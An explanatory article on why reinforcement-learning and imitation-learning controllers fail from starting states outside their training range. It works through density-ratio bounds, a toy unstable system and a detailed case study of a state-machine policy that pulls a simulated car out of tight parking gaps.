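# Distribution shift in initial conditions: why learned controllers fail from extreme starting states

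## Starting states, distribution shift and what makes a policy brittle

A learned controller, or policy, is a rule that takes a system's observations and returns its next action. Such policies steer cars, keep simulated bodies upright and move robot arms. A training procedure fits the rule to experience, which usually comes in episodes. An episode begins when a simulator or a person puts the system and its surroundings into a starting state, such as a car and obstacles at rest in particular positions. It ends when the system reaches its goal, breaks a safety condition or runs out of time.

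Distribution shift in initial conditions means that the starting states in use differ from those in training. A policy can succeed in nearly every training episode and still fail from a start just outside the training range, even one that a different controller would handle easily. The training score doesn't reflect these failures because no training episode began from such a start.

The two main ways to train a policy are reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, a designer assigns a numerical reward to each step, and an algorithm changes the policy by trial and error to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode. In imitation learning, an algorithm fits the policy to the choices of a demonstrator doing the task. Both methods use data from episodes that began in some range of starting states. In simulated walking, a narrow range makes learning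 more efficient, while a broader range gives a more robust policy, according to *Learning to Locomote* (2020).

### What training optimizes and what testing measures

Let p stand for the distribution of training starts and q for the distribution of test starts. Let R(π, s) be the expected return when policy π begins in state s. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π, p) = the average of R(π, s) over starts s drawn from p.

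The test freezes that policy and measures J(π, q), the same average over starts drawn from q. If an episode earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, both quantities are success rates. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set up the general version of this problem, where "zero-shot" means that the policy gets no further training before the test. They call the difference J(π, p) − J(π, q) the generalisation gap and warn against relying on it alone. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero, and a test distribution easier than the training one can hide a weakness.

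A policy's behavior in states that never come up in training has no effect on J(π, p). In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) define the shift the same way, as a difference between training and test starting states, and say that an end-to-end policy "can behave arbitrarily" when the starting states change. Their simplest task shows why. A policy learns by imitation from ten demonstrations, and in every one the agent begins in the top left corner of a square and the goal is in the bottom right. Both "go to the goal" and "go down and to the right" fit those demonstrations. One of their test variations moves the goal to the bottom left, so the two rules no longer lead to the same behavior.

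The InitShift task in *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, is an even smaller example. It is a tree with two levels of left-or-right choices and a reward at each of the four ends. The expert starts at the root and always walks to the best end, which is on the right. The learner starts one step down the left branch and can reach only the two left-hand ends. The demonstrations never cover that branch, so the learner cannot tell from them which of the two ends is better. A person could give it that information by comparing the two ends.

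Reinforcement learning can have this problem too, even though it gathers its own data. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) point out that to do well on a single task, a policy only has to choose correctly in the states along the best path. They built a cross-shaped grid in which the agent has to walk to the centre. Each of the four training tasks has its own starting position and background colour. Along the best paths, the colour perfectly predicts the correct move, so a policy can perform perfectly in training by learning which way to go on each colour. A policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, did not generalise to a new background colour, but one trained with their modified version did. The modified version begins each episode with a random number of purely exploratory steps and treats wherever the agent ends up as the starting state.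 This pairs every colour with every correct move, which breaks the false association.

An older experiment shows that even a small change can make a policy fail. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, to cross a lava lake by a bridge, then tested them with the bridge one cell higher or lower. Reaching the goal adds 50 points, each step subtracts 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. After a million training steps, the average test returns were −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. Both algorithms received the entire grid as input, including the lava, so they always had the information needed to find the new bridge. The policies had never needed to use that information in training because the bridge had always been in the same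 place.

### Where a shift can enter

"Distribution shift" covers much more than a change of starts. In June 2026 Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the possibilities by writing out what happens in one step of interaction. There is a state s, the policy receives an observation o, it takes an action a, the state becomes s′, and a reward r follows. The probability of the whole step factors into five pieces:

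p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Each piece can change by itself. A change in the starting state alters the first factor at the moment of reset, so the agent begins elsewhere or the scene has a different layout. A change in observation alters what the sensors report about the same state, as when somebody tilts a camera. A change in policy implementation alters the actions that the same learned parameters produce, for instance because the deployed version rounds its numbers more coarsely. A change in dynamics alters where the same action in the same state leads. A change in reward alters the score for the same behaviour.

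The subject here is only the first factor, which Wibowo and colleagues define narrowly. After reset, each state results from the dynamics and the policy's own earlier actions, so a robot drifting into unfamiliar states halfway through an episode doesn't count as a shift in starting states.

They also give an example of a shift in starting states that a policy's first observations cannot reveal. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera reports the side correctly. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but its camera is now mirrored, so it still observes "left" 70% of the time. The mirrored motion can show that something has changed only once the agent moves.

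Wibowo and colleagues tested whether it matters in practice which factor changes, using a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles, one goal and an agent that observes only the cells around it. They ran three standard algorithms: DQN, which learns a value for each action and reuses stored experience, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly from fresh experience. After episode 250 of 400, they changed one component and let learning continue. To change the starting state, they moved the agent's start from the bottom of the grid to the right-hand side and left the goal and obstacles in place. The table gives their adaptation score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines success before and after the change, success at the end, and the speed and extent of recovery.

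| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

DQN performs best under changed dynamics and changed rewards, A2C under changed starting states, and PPO under the other two changes. DQN had the highest success rate of the three before the starting states changed, 0.958, but ended with the lowest, 0.484. A2C went from 0.813 to 0.808.

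These numbers need some caution. Each condition had only five runs, and Wibowo and colleagues say that several differences between methods are small compared with the variation across runs. More importantly, training continued after the change, so the experiment measures how well an algorithm relearns rather than how a frozen policy performs. They do report the immediate drop before any relearning, but it covers only one episode per run. Their success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one episode can shift it by at most 0.02. DQN's drop of 0.020 under the new starts therefore means that it failed its first episode from the new side in all five runs, but doesn't show how it would have done in a second episode without relearning.

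Better evidence on frozen policies comes from the RL-ViGen benchmark, whose results Wibowo and colleagues regroup by component. Seven methods learned to drive on simulated highways and were then tested, without further training, in different weather or on roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels. Wibowo and colleagues count both kinds of change as changes of starting state. SVEA had a slightly higher return in mildly altered weather than in training (98 against about 90), but its return fell to 3.3 on the new roads. DrQ had the lowest training return of the seven, about 38, and the highest on the new roads, 16. The training figures are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read them off published curves, but reading errors would not erase gaps this large. Calling a policy "robust to shifts in starting state" is therefore too broad without specifying which starting states.

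### A pendulum's mass as part of the starting state

The five-part scheme looks clean until one tries it on a quantity that stays fixed through an episode. Take a pendulum of length l with a weight of mass m at its end, which a motor must balance upright. If θ is the angle from upright and u the motor's torque, then

angular acceleration = (g / l) · sin θ + u / (m · l²).

If a controller is trained on a pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and tested on one with a mass of 2 kg, the same torque has half the effect. If we take the state to be angle and speed, the same action in the same state now leads to a different next state. This is a shift in dynamics, and Wibowo and colleagues classify changes in pendulum mass that way.

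A change in the pendulum's mass can also be described as a shift in starting states. If the state includes mass as well as angle and speed, and mass stays constant from one step to the next, then a single law of motion covers every pendulum. The dynamics are the same in training and testing, but training episodes start with a mass of 1 and test episodes start with a mass of 2. Nothing physical differs between the two descriptions, so the policy fails in the same episodes under either one.

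Kirk and colleagues build their whole framework on treating the context as part of the state. In their definition of a contextual Markov decision process, the full state combines an ordinary state with a context that the environment draws at the start of an episode and that stays fixed until the end. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) likewise treats the context as one part of the starting-state distribution, and allows it to influence rewards, observations and transitions. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) instead separates the context from the starting state. It gives the context its own training and evaluation distributions, and lets the dynamics and the starting-state distribution depend on it. Wibowo and colleagues count road layout as starting state and mass as dynamics, but this division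 is a convention, since a wall or a roundabout changes where an action leads just as surely as a heavier weight does.

The line between starting states and dynamics depends on what the modeller includes in the state. Kirk and colleagues note that even a simulator's random seed could serve as context, which would make every chance event in an episode a feature of its starting state. They sensibly decline to do this, because nobody can choose the seed outside a simulator.

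Two differences do survive the change of notation, and both bear on what can be done about a failure.

It also matters whether the policy can observe the quantity. A cart's position is usually in the sensor readings, but the mass of a load often isn't, so two starts that need different actions can look identical to the policy. A policy that reacts only to its current reading must treat them alike, while one with memory can work out the mass from how the system responds to the first few pushes. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) describes a wheeled robot whose load has a fixed mass for the episode, while the friction of the ground varies as it drives. The robot observes its own velocity, which depends on the mass, the friction and the torque on its wheels. Friction can be treated only partly as a starting condition. Its value at the first step belongs to the starting state, but the rule for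 how it changes afterwards is part of the dynamics, so a new rule is a change of dynamics.

The other difference is whether the policy's own actions can change the quantity. Weltevrede and colleagues call a state reachable if some sequence of actions has a non-zero probability of leading to it from a training start. A car that always starts in the middle of a car park can drive to the edge, so exploration during training can cover the edge too. Driving doesn't change the car's mass or, barring a collision, the distance between two parked vehicles, so the designer sets the range of these quantities in training. Exploration can still help a little, as the coloured backgrounds showed, by stopping the policy from relying on irrelevant features, but the length of a parking gap is relevant to getting out of it.

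Naming the quantity and its two ranges (mass 1 kg in training, 2 kg in test) is safer than relying heavily on the label.

### Rare starts and extreme starts

Two distributions of starting states can differ in how often they produce each state, or in which states they can produce at all. The set of states a distribution can produce is its support. A change in frequency within the support is a much milder problem than a change in the support itself.

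Let f(s) be the probability that the frozen policy fails from start s. The failure rate in training is F(p) = ∫ f(s) p(s) ds, and the failure rate in the test is F(q) = ∫ f(s) q(s) ds. Suppose that the test produces no start that training could not, and let M be the largest value that the ratio q(s)/p(s) takes. Then

F(q) = ∫ f(s) · [q(s)/p(s)] · p(s) ds ≤ M · ∫ f(s) p(s) ds = M · F(p).

The test failure rate is at most M times the training failure rate. This bound holds for any policy, task or learning algorithm, as long as f is the same function in both integrals, so that only the distribution of starting states changes.

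In 2020, Inala and colleagues tested state-machine policies on a task in which a simulated car has to pull out of a gap between two parked cars. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes these policies as a finite set of modes with a rule for moving between them. Suppose training draws gaps evenly between 11 and 13 metres, with density 1/2 per metre, and the test draws them evenly between 11 and 12 metres, with density 1 per metre. The ratio of test density to training density is 2 everywhere in the test range, so M = 2. A policy that fails in 1% of training episodes fails in at most 2% of test episodes, and it reaches 2% only if all its training failures occur in gaps shorter than 12 metres.

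If training instead draws evenly between 12 and 13.5 metres and the test stays the same, the training density is zero between 11 and 12 metres, so the ratio has no upper limit and no finite M exists. Even if the training failure rate is exactly zero, the test failure rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on how the policy extends beyond its data.

Partly overlapping ranges are an intermediate case. If training draws evenly from 12 to 13.5 metres and the test draws evenly from 11 to 13, half of the test starts lie outside the training range. On the other half, the ratio of test density to training density is 1/2 divided by 2/3, or 0.75. The test failure rate is therefore at most 0.75 times the training failure rate plus 0.5, where the 0.5 allows for failure from every start outside the training range.

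A policy can also fail from starting states inside the training support if they are rare enough. Suppose only one training gap in a thousand is shorter than 12 metres, and the test again uses only those gaps. M is now 1,000. A policy that fails in every short gap can still succeed in 99.9% of training episodes, yet it fails every test. These starts are rare rather than extreme, but a designer could not distinguish the two cases from the training score.

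The training failure rate in this calculation must be measured on fresh draws from p, but many policies learn from a fixed list of starts. In Procgen, a set of video games that Kirk and colleagues use as their running example, the policy trains on 200 levels and is tested on the full range of levels the generator can make. Its score on the 200 training levels is a poor estimate of F(p), because training has fitted the policy to them. If 300 episodes from fresh draws contain no failures, F(p) is below about 1% with 95% confidence, and with M = 2, F(q) is below about 2%.

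Reinforcement-learning theory uses a similar ratio to help choose training starts. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a bound on how far a policy falls short of the best one. For each state, the ratio compares how often the best policy visits it with how likely training is to start there, and the bound grows with the largest such ratio. By that measure, training starts should cover the states that a good policy visits, including those it reaches only late in an episode.

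### Success set, solvable set and brittleness

Sometimes a policy fails from a test start because no controller could succeed from there, as when a gap is too short for any car. A policy's success set contains every starting state from which it succeeds, while the solvable set contains every starting state from which some controller could succeed. A policy is brittle if it fails from solvable starts that lie only slightly beyond its training starts.

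A system with a single number as its state shows all of this. Call the state x and the action u, and let

next x = 2x + u, with u limited to between −1 and 1.

Without control, x doubles at every step, much as a broom balanced on a palm tips faster the further it leans. The task is to bring x to zero and keep it there.

The solvable starts are those with |x| below 1. If |x| is at most 0.5, the action u = −2x is within the limits and brings x to zero in one step. If |x| is larger, the best action is full force towards zero, which turns |x| into 2|x| − 1. Each such step doubles the distance from |x| to 1, so a start at 0.9 goes to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and then to zero. At |x| = 1, full force only holds the system where it is, and above 1, |x| grows whatever the controller does.

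Now suppose a policy outputs −2x when |x| is at most 0.4, and an action of fixed size 0.8 when |x| is larger. If the training starts all lie between −0.4 and 0.4, the policy brings x to zero in a single step from every one of them. No controller could do better, so further training on these starts would not improve the policy.

Beyond 0.4, each step under the policy changes |x| to 2|x| − 0.8. A start at 0.7 goes to 0.6, then 0.4, then zero, so the policy succeeds from many starts that it never trained on. A start at 0.8 stays there, because 2 × 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.8. A start at 0.81 goes to 0.82, 0.84, 0.88, 0.96 and then 1.12, where it has permanently left the solvable set. Before that last step, pushing slightly harder would still have brought it back. The success set is |x| below 0.8 and the solvable set is |x| below 1, so failures from 0.8 up to 1 are due to the policy.

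How brittle a policy is depends on the training range as well as on the policy, and on what counts as a slight shift. With training starts up to 0.4, this policy first fails at twice the training range, which is arguably a respectable margin. If the training starts had gone up to 0.79, the same policy would still succeed from all of them but fail almost immediately beyond them. Its success rate in training would be 100% in both cases. Only the number of steps needed to reach zero would suggest a problem, since a start at 0.79 takes seven and a start at 0.4 takes one.

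Other policies with the same perfect record on starts up to 0.4 do much worse or much better beyond that range. A policy that outputs −2x up to 0.4 and zero beyond it is clearly brittle, since a start of 0.41 grows to 0.82 and then to 1.64. A policy that keeps increasing its push up to full force succeeds from every solvable start. Results on the training starts cannot be used to distinguish the three policies, because all three act identically there.

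States beyond 0.4 are reachable. A push of 0.1 in the wrong direction takes the state from 0.4 to 0.9, so an algorithm that explored would encounter them. A good policy never makes that push, so as a policy improves, its own experience contains fewer of the states where it would fail.

The example also separates four words that are easy to run together.

A start is extreme if it lies outside the training support, and rare if it lies inside but seldom comes up in training. Neither term describes how difficult the start is. If a policy's training starts lie between 0.6 and 0.9, for example, a start at 0.1 is extreme but probably harmless, because the system passes through small values of x on its way to zero.

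A start is hard if few courses of action lead to success. In this system, the next state after a solvable start x is solvable only if |2x + u| is below 1, and the share of permitted actions that achieve this is 1 − |x|. That share is 80% at x = 0.2 but only 5% at x = 0.95, where a small error in the action can make the next state unsolvable. Hardness depends on the task rather than the training data, so a hard start can still be common in training.

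A starting state is unsolvable if no controller can succeed from it. Including unsolvable states in a test makes a policy look worse than it is. For example, the policy above fails 36% of the time when starts are spread evenly over |x| ≤ 1.25. Starts with |x| ≥ 1 are unsolvable and account for 20 of those 36 percentage points, so only the other 16 are due to the policy.

Researchers usually cannot write a one-line formula for the solvable set of a car or a walking robot. A start is solvable if another controller succeeds from it, but it may be solvable even if every controller tried so far fails. The success set is also hard to determine, because testing samples it one point at a time. Leike and colleagues remark that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none. A controller could succeed from a thousand starts with |x| below 0.79 and still fail at 0.8. Ruling out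 failures throughout a range of starts requires a proof that covers the whole range.

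## A simulated car leaving a tight parking space

The parking gaps in the calculations above come from *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained a simulated car to drive out from between two parked cars 12 to 13.5 metres apart, then tested it with the parked cars 11 to 12 metres apart. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning scored almost perfectly in training but did badly in the test. A policy with three modes and a few fixed numbers succeeded in every test episode.

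The two ranges meet only at 12 metres, so the density-ratio bound gives no guarantee here. Inala and colleagues say their test distribution "includes the extreme states never encountered during training".

### The task

The state consists of the position (x, y) of the car's centre, the car's orientation θ, and the distance d between the two parked cars. This distance is fixed within each episode and is the only quantity whose range differs between training and testing.

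At each step the policy chooses a velocity v and a steering angle ψ. It sets the velocity directly, where a real driver would set the acceleration, because the car moves slowly enough for the difference not to matter. The car then moves according to the standard bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. In its usual form, with L for the distance between the axles,

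rate of change of x = v · cos θ

rate of change of y = v · sin θ

rate of change of θ = (v / L) · tan ψ.

The task is to reach the adjacent lane without a collision. Inala and colleagues express this with two functions of the state. The safety function φ_S is positive when the state is unsafe, and the goal function φ_G is positive when the car has not reached its goal. Larger values mean a worse violation or a greater distance from the goal. An episode succeeds if φ_S never rises above zero and φ_G is at or below zero at the end. The reward for a whole episode is

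R = −max(0, φ_G at the last step) − the sum of max(0, φ_S) over all steps,

so a perfect episode earns 0 and every other episode earns less. The safety check rejects policies that leave the permitted area as well as those that crash the car, according to *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*.

The car's motion and the trained policy are both deterministic, so the starting state determines the whole episode. A given policy therefore either always succeeds or always fails from a particular start.

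Inala and colleagues do not give the length of the cars or the points between which they measure d, and the first author's publication list links to no code that could be checked. d is more plausibly the distance between the centres of the parked cars than the gap between their bumpers, because a bumper-to-bumper gap of 11 metres, the tightest tested, would leave a 4.5-metre car 6.5 metres to spare, and getting out would take little skill. If d is measured between centres, it includes half of each parked car and the whole of the moving car, so if all three cars have length ℓ, the free space is d − 2ℓ. With cars 5 metres long, that would be 2 to 3.5 metres in training and 1 to 2 metres in testing.

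### Why a tighter space needs more strokes

A driver leaving a tight space moves forward with the wheels turned towards the lane, then backward with the wheels turned the other way, and repeats this until the car points far enough outward to clear the car in front. Here, a stroke is one forward or backward movement.

In the bicycle model, a car with its wheels at a constant angle ψ follows a circle of radius R = L / tan ψ, so a stroke of length s turns it by s/R radians. When the car backs up with its wheels turned the other way, v and tan ψ both change sign, so their product keeps its sign and the car continues turning towards the lane. The backward stroke undoes most of the sideways movement from the forward stroke, but the changes in heading add up.

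If the car needs to turn by an angle α before it can leave, then

number of strokes ≈ α · R / s, rounded up.

If the turning radius is 7.5 metres and the needed angle is one third of a radian (about 19 degrees), α · R is 2.5 metres. The car then needs 3 strokes with 1 metre of free space, 5 with 0.5 metres, and 10 with 0.25 metres.

This simplified model assumes that the angles are small, that the driver uses all the free space on every stroke, and that the car turns equally tightly in both directions. It also ignores how the clearances change as the car rotates. But it does show how the difficulty grows, with each halving of the free space roughly doubling the number of strokes while each stroke stays as simple as before.

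Inala and colleagues use the term inductive generalization for success on tasks that need more repetitions of a behaviour than any training task did. Inala illustrates the idea with this same example in *Research Statement*, where a few parking scenarios are enough to show that the car has to go back and forth, and the same logic extends to gaps much smaller than those in the scenarios.

A policy without memory can't easily express this logic. When the car is halfway between the two parked cars, whether it should go forward or backward depends on which way it was already going, and its position doesn't reveal that. In many physical systems the velocity would, but here velocity is an action and isn't part of the state. The only other clue is the angle θ, which grows with every stroke. A memoryless policy could go forward while θ is in one band, backward while it is in the next, and so on.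 Each band would be s/R wide, which is about 7.6 degrees when the car has 1 metre of free space and 1.9 degrees when it has 0.25 metres. Because the bands differ for each gap size, a policy that learns them for wide gaps doesn't thereby learn them for narrow ones.

With memory, a single rule covers every gap: keep going until you are close to a car, then reverse.

### The learned policy, mode by mode

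A state-machine policy stores this kind of memory as a mode. Each mode has a rule that computes the action from the current observation and a set of conditions for switching to other modes. The policy stays in its mode until one of those conditions holds. If several hold at once, it follows the one that the observation satisfies by the largest margin.

Inala and colleagues limited the car's policy to constant actions and simple inequalities, and their algorithm found the policy below. The distance to the car in front is d_f, and the distance to the car behind is d_b. The steering angles are evidently in radians, with positive values to the left.

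| Mode | Velocity | Steering | Movement | Switches when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 2.4 | 0.35 | forward, to the left | d_f ≤ 0.31 (to m2) or x ≤ −1.13 (to m3) |
| m2 | −2.0 | −0.09 | backward, to the right | d_b ≤ 0.33 (to m1) |
| m3 | 1.6 | −0.35 | forward, to the right | θ ≤ 1.58 (stops) |

The episode begins in a start mode that passes straight to m1, in which the car drives forward with its wheels 20 degrees to the left until it is 0.31 from the car in front. It then backs up with its wheels 5 degrees to the right until it is 0.33 from the car behind. It repeats these two moves until x falls to −1.13 during a forward stroke, at which point it is far enough sideways to clear the car in front. In m3 it steers right to line up with the lane. The policy stops when the car is within about half a degree of straight along the road, which is an orientation of π/2, or about 1.571.

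The policy contains ten learned numbers: two for the action in each mode and four thresholds. None of them depends on d. The rules use the car's distance from its neighbours, so the policy does not need the size of the gap as an input. When the gap shrinks, each stroke ends sooner and the loop runs more times.

The limit on the number of modes also matters, because a state machine with many modes could solve the training gaps with a fixed series of strokes, one mode per stroke, and then run out of modes in a tighter gap. With three modes, only two are available for the strokes, since the car needs the last one to straighten up. Any start that takes more than two strokes therefore forces the policy to reuse a mode, which creates the loop.

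The form of the policy allows any number of repetitions, but its learned thresholds prevent it from handling arbitrarily small gaps. The car changes direction with 0.31 metres left in front and 0.33 metres behind, assuming these distances are in metres and measured between bumpers. Each stroke is therefore 0.64 metres shorter than the free space, so with only 0.64 metres free the car could not move at all. By the simple model, a driver who used the whole space would still get out in 4 strokes.

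A person can change that minimum because the rules are readable. Inala and colleagues edited the policy by hand. They first raised the steering angle in m1 from 0.35 to its maximum of 0.5, which makes the car turn about 50% more per metre. They then lowered both distance thresholds to 0.1, which lengthens every stroke by 0.44 metres. With 1 metre of free space, strokes would grow from 0.36 to 0.8 metres. The lower thresholds reduce the safety margin, because the car now comes within 0.1 metres of its neighbours. Inala and colleagues note that there is no straightforward way to make such changes to a neural network.

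### Adaptive teaching

Standard optimization methods struggle to find even these ten numbers because they work by making small changes and keeping the ones that help. In a state machine, a small change to a threshold may do nothing, or it may add a whole stroke and send the car into a collision. The algorithm also has to choose which observation each switching condition uses, and it cannot make that choice in small steps.

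Inala and colleagues used direct optimization as one baseline. They replaced the discrete choices with continuous weights, optimized over batches of ten starts, and restarted from a random point whenever progress stalled. They ran ten parallel threads until they found a solution or two hours had passed. The resulting policies performed poorly even on the training starts.

The paper's own method, adaptive teaching, divides the work between a teacher and a student. For each training start separately, the teacher looks for a sequence of actions and durations, such as forward and left for 0.4 seconds, then backward and right for 0.3 seconds. The sequence is "loop-free", meaning that it has no conditions, doesn't react to anything and ends without repeating. Both the actions and the durations can change by tiny amounts, so gradient-based optimization works well. But every start needs its own sequence,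 and none of these sequences is useful for a new gap.

The student is the state machine. It has to reproduce all the teacher's sequences with a single set of modes and thresholds.

If the teacher worked alone, the student's job might be impossible. Many different sequences get a car out of the same gap. The teacher might find three long strokes with sharp steering for one start and five uneven strokes with varied steering for another, and no machine with three modes could imitate both. The teacher therefore also has to favour sequences that the current student could plausibly produce. For each start s_k it chooses the sequence τ that maximizes

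λ · R(τ) + log p(τ | π, s_k),

where R(τ) is the reward of the sequence and p(τ | π, s_k) is the probability that the student π would produce it from s_k. The student then chooses the policy π that maximizes

the sum over all starts of log p(τ_k | π, s_k).

The student and teacher take turns, with the student learning to match the teacher's sequences and the teacher searching for high-reward sequences close to what the student already does. Inala and colleagues set λ to 100 in all their experiments, so raising the reward by 0.01 adds as much to the teacher's objective as making the sequence 2.7 times more probable under the student's policy.

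Both steps follow from one objective, the logarithm of the average of e^(λR) over the student's own episodes. The exponential gives nearly all the weight to episodes that go well. With λ = 100, an episode with a reward of −0.1 counts about 1/22,000 as much as a perfect one. Maximizing this objective directly is hard, but for any distribution q over sequences it is at least as large as

the average under q of λR(τ) + log p(τ | π) − log q(τ).

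The teacher improves this lower bound by choosing the sequences, and the student improves it by changing the policy.

The student needs some randomness during learning for the probabilities to make sense. Each action value and threshold has a mean and a spread, and the student draws new values whenever it changes mode. The finished policy has no such randomness.

Computing the exact probability of a sequence is still too hard, so the teacher uses an approximation. It samples episodes from the current student, keeps the ten that best combine high probability with high reward, and then runs a gradient-based optimization that penalizes distance from those ten.

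The student's fitting step also alternates between two parts. The first estimates the probability that each segment of the teacher's sequences belongs to each mode. In one example from the paper, a segment belongs to one mode with probability 0.65 and to another with probability 0.35. The second part sets each mode's action to the average of the segments' actions, weighted by these probabilities. If two segments with steering angles of 0.3 and 0.4 belong to mode m1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, m1 gets a steering angle of (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 1.5 = 0.34.

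The student learns each switching condition by searching for an inequality that first becomes true when the teacher's segment ends. The car has five observed quantities, and each can have an upper or a lower threshold, so every switch has ten candidate forms.

Training on a range of gaps d can lead the student to end each stroke based on the distance to a parked car (d_f or d_b), which also matters in gaps tighter than any in training. If every training episode had the same gap, a threshold on the car's position y would mark the end of a stroke about as well. When d varies, at least one parked car stands in a different place each time, so a fixed position no longer fits all the sequences, but a fixed distance to that car still does.

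The paper uses two starting states to illustrate the effect of letting the teacher adapt. In the first round, the teacher found sequences with a perfect reward of 0 from both starts, but the student's imitations earned only −0.30 and −0.36. In the second round, the teacher's rewards were still 0, but the student's improved to −0.15 and −0.04 because the teacher had found equally good sequences that were easier to imitate. Training took fewer than five rounds for the car and 13 for the slowest benchmark.

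### The neural policies

Inala and colleagues compared the state machine with a feed-forward neural network, which has no memory, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from step to step. They trained both networks with PPO for 10 million steps. They trained each method, including their own, five times on each benchmark and kept the run with the best training performance. They then measured success over 1,000 episodes from each of the training and test distributions.

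The feed-forward network nearly always succeeded in training but generalised poorly to the tighter gaps. The LSTM policies often performed badly even in training, and they generalised worse than the feed-forward ones. The state machine succeeded in all 1,000 test episodes, so its true failure rate on the test distribution is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

The state machine's success also means that the sampled test starts were solvable, so the network's failures within a metre of its training range show that it is brittle.

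Only for the car task, Inala and colleagues added the previous step's observations to the network's input, and they found this essential for good performance in training. Two successive positions show which way the car is moving, so the network had the information it needed to follow the simple rule of continuing until close and then reversing. A lack of memory therefore does not explain its failure. Instead of repeating these moves, the car's plotted path follows an irregular course that happens to work in a training gap but ends in a collision in a test gap. Inala and colleagues conclude that the networks over-specialize to the states they see in training.

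That account fits the evidence, but the methods being compared differ in several ways. The teacher used the equations of motion to optimize its sequences, while PPO had to learn from trial and error. Inala and colleagues reply that the networks reached nearly perfect training scores without those equations, and that they were mainly interested in the test scores. The training scores show that the networks had enough information to solve the training gaps, but the equations may still have affected which of the many successful policies each method found.

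Adaptive teaching scored the car's distance from the goal only at the end of an episode, whereas PPO's reward penalized that distance at every step and subtracted another 10 at each unsafe step. Inala and colleagues tried several versions of PPO's reward and five sizes of safety penalty, and kept the combination with the best training success. Penalizing distance at every step rewards speed, which created an incentive for the network, but not the state machine, to leave smaller safety margins.

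The direct-optimization baseline used the same type of state machine and still failed in training, so a suitable form of policy isn't enough if the learning method cannot find good values for it. The experiment lacks an equally informative baseline, a neural network trained to imitate the teacher's sequences. If that network had learned the regular back-and-forth pattern and generalised, the success would be due more to the teacher's data than to the state machine. Later work, including *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, attributes much of the reported advantage of programmatic policies to differences in training.

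Keeping the best of five runs also means that the thousand episodes measure one policy precisely, but not how often the method produces a policy that good. If only one run in five finds a policy that generalises, the chance that five runs include at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If that policy also has the best training score, the method looks perfect. The selection could equally well have hurt the networks, because when several runs have nearly the same training score, the best of them may not be the one that copes best with tighter gaps.

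### Where the neural policy also generalised

The car was one of eight benchmarks. Inala and colleagues plotted the results for six of them and put those for the other two, Acrobot and Mountain car, in an appendix. The table's last column refers to the feed-forward network.

| Benchmark | Training | Test | Did the network generalise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | gap of 12–13.5 m | gap of 11–12 m | No |
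| Quad | course of 40 m | course of 80 m | No |
| QuadPO | course of 60 m | course of 120 m | No, and weak in training |
| Cart-pole | 5 s, pole length 0.5 | 300 s, pole length 1.0 | No |
| Pendulum | mass of 1–1.5 kg | mass of 1.5–5 kg | Yes, but slower |
| Swimmer | segment length 1 | segment length 0.75 | Yes, but slower |
| Acrobot | masses of 0.2–0.5 | masses of 0.5–2 | Yes |
| Mountain car | power of 0.0005–0.0015 | power of 0.0003–0.0005 | Yes |

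In Quad, a small flying robot has to get through an obstacle course by controlling its vertical acceleration. QuadPO hides the obstacles from the policy but spaces them regularly, so a repeated motion can still avoid them. In Cart-pole, the controller has to balance a pole on a moving cart. A motor has to swing up one hinged link in Pendulum and two in Acrobot. Swimmer is a jointed body that moves through a thick liquid, and Mountain car is an underpowered car that has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out.

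The state machines had perfect test scores on Car, Pendulum, Cart-pole and Swimmer. On Quad and QuadPO they sometimes collided, but only towards the end of the course.

The length of a Cart-pole episode isn't part of the starting state, unlike the gap, the masses and the segment lengths. Increasing it from 5 seconds to 300 makes the policy balance the pole for 60 times as long, even from the same starting position. The benchmark also doubles the length of the pole, so it's impossible to tell from the result which change caused the failure.

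A need for more repetitions doesn't always make a neural policy fail, since some of the four successes also required them. With a weaker engine, the mountain car has to rock back and forth more often, but the network still reached the top, taking about 26% less time than the state machine in the test. On Acrobot, the network was faster than the state machine in training but took about 42% longer in the test. On Swimmer, it needed about 45 seconds to cover 10 units of distance, against 35 for the state machine.

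One likely reason is that in some of these tasks, a simple rule without memory produces the repetition. The state machine for the pendulum pushes in the direction the pendulum is already moving, which Inala and colleagues call optimal. The policy can observe the speed, so it doesn't need to remember which way the pendulum was going or how many times it has swung. A heavier pendulum needs more swings, but the rule stays the same. Rocking a car out of a valley works much the same way.

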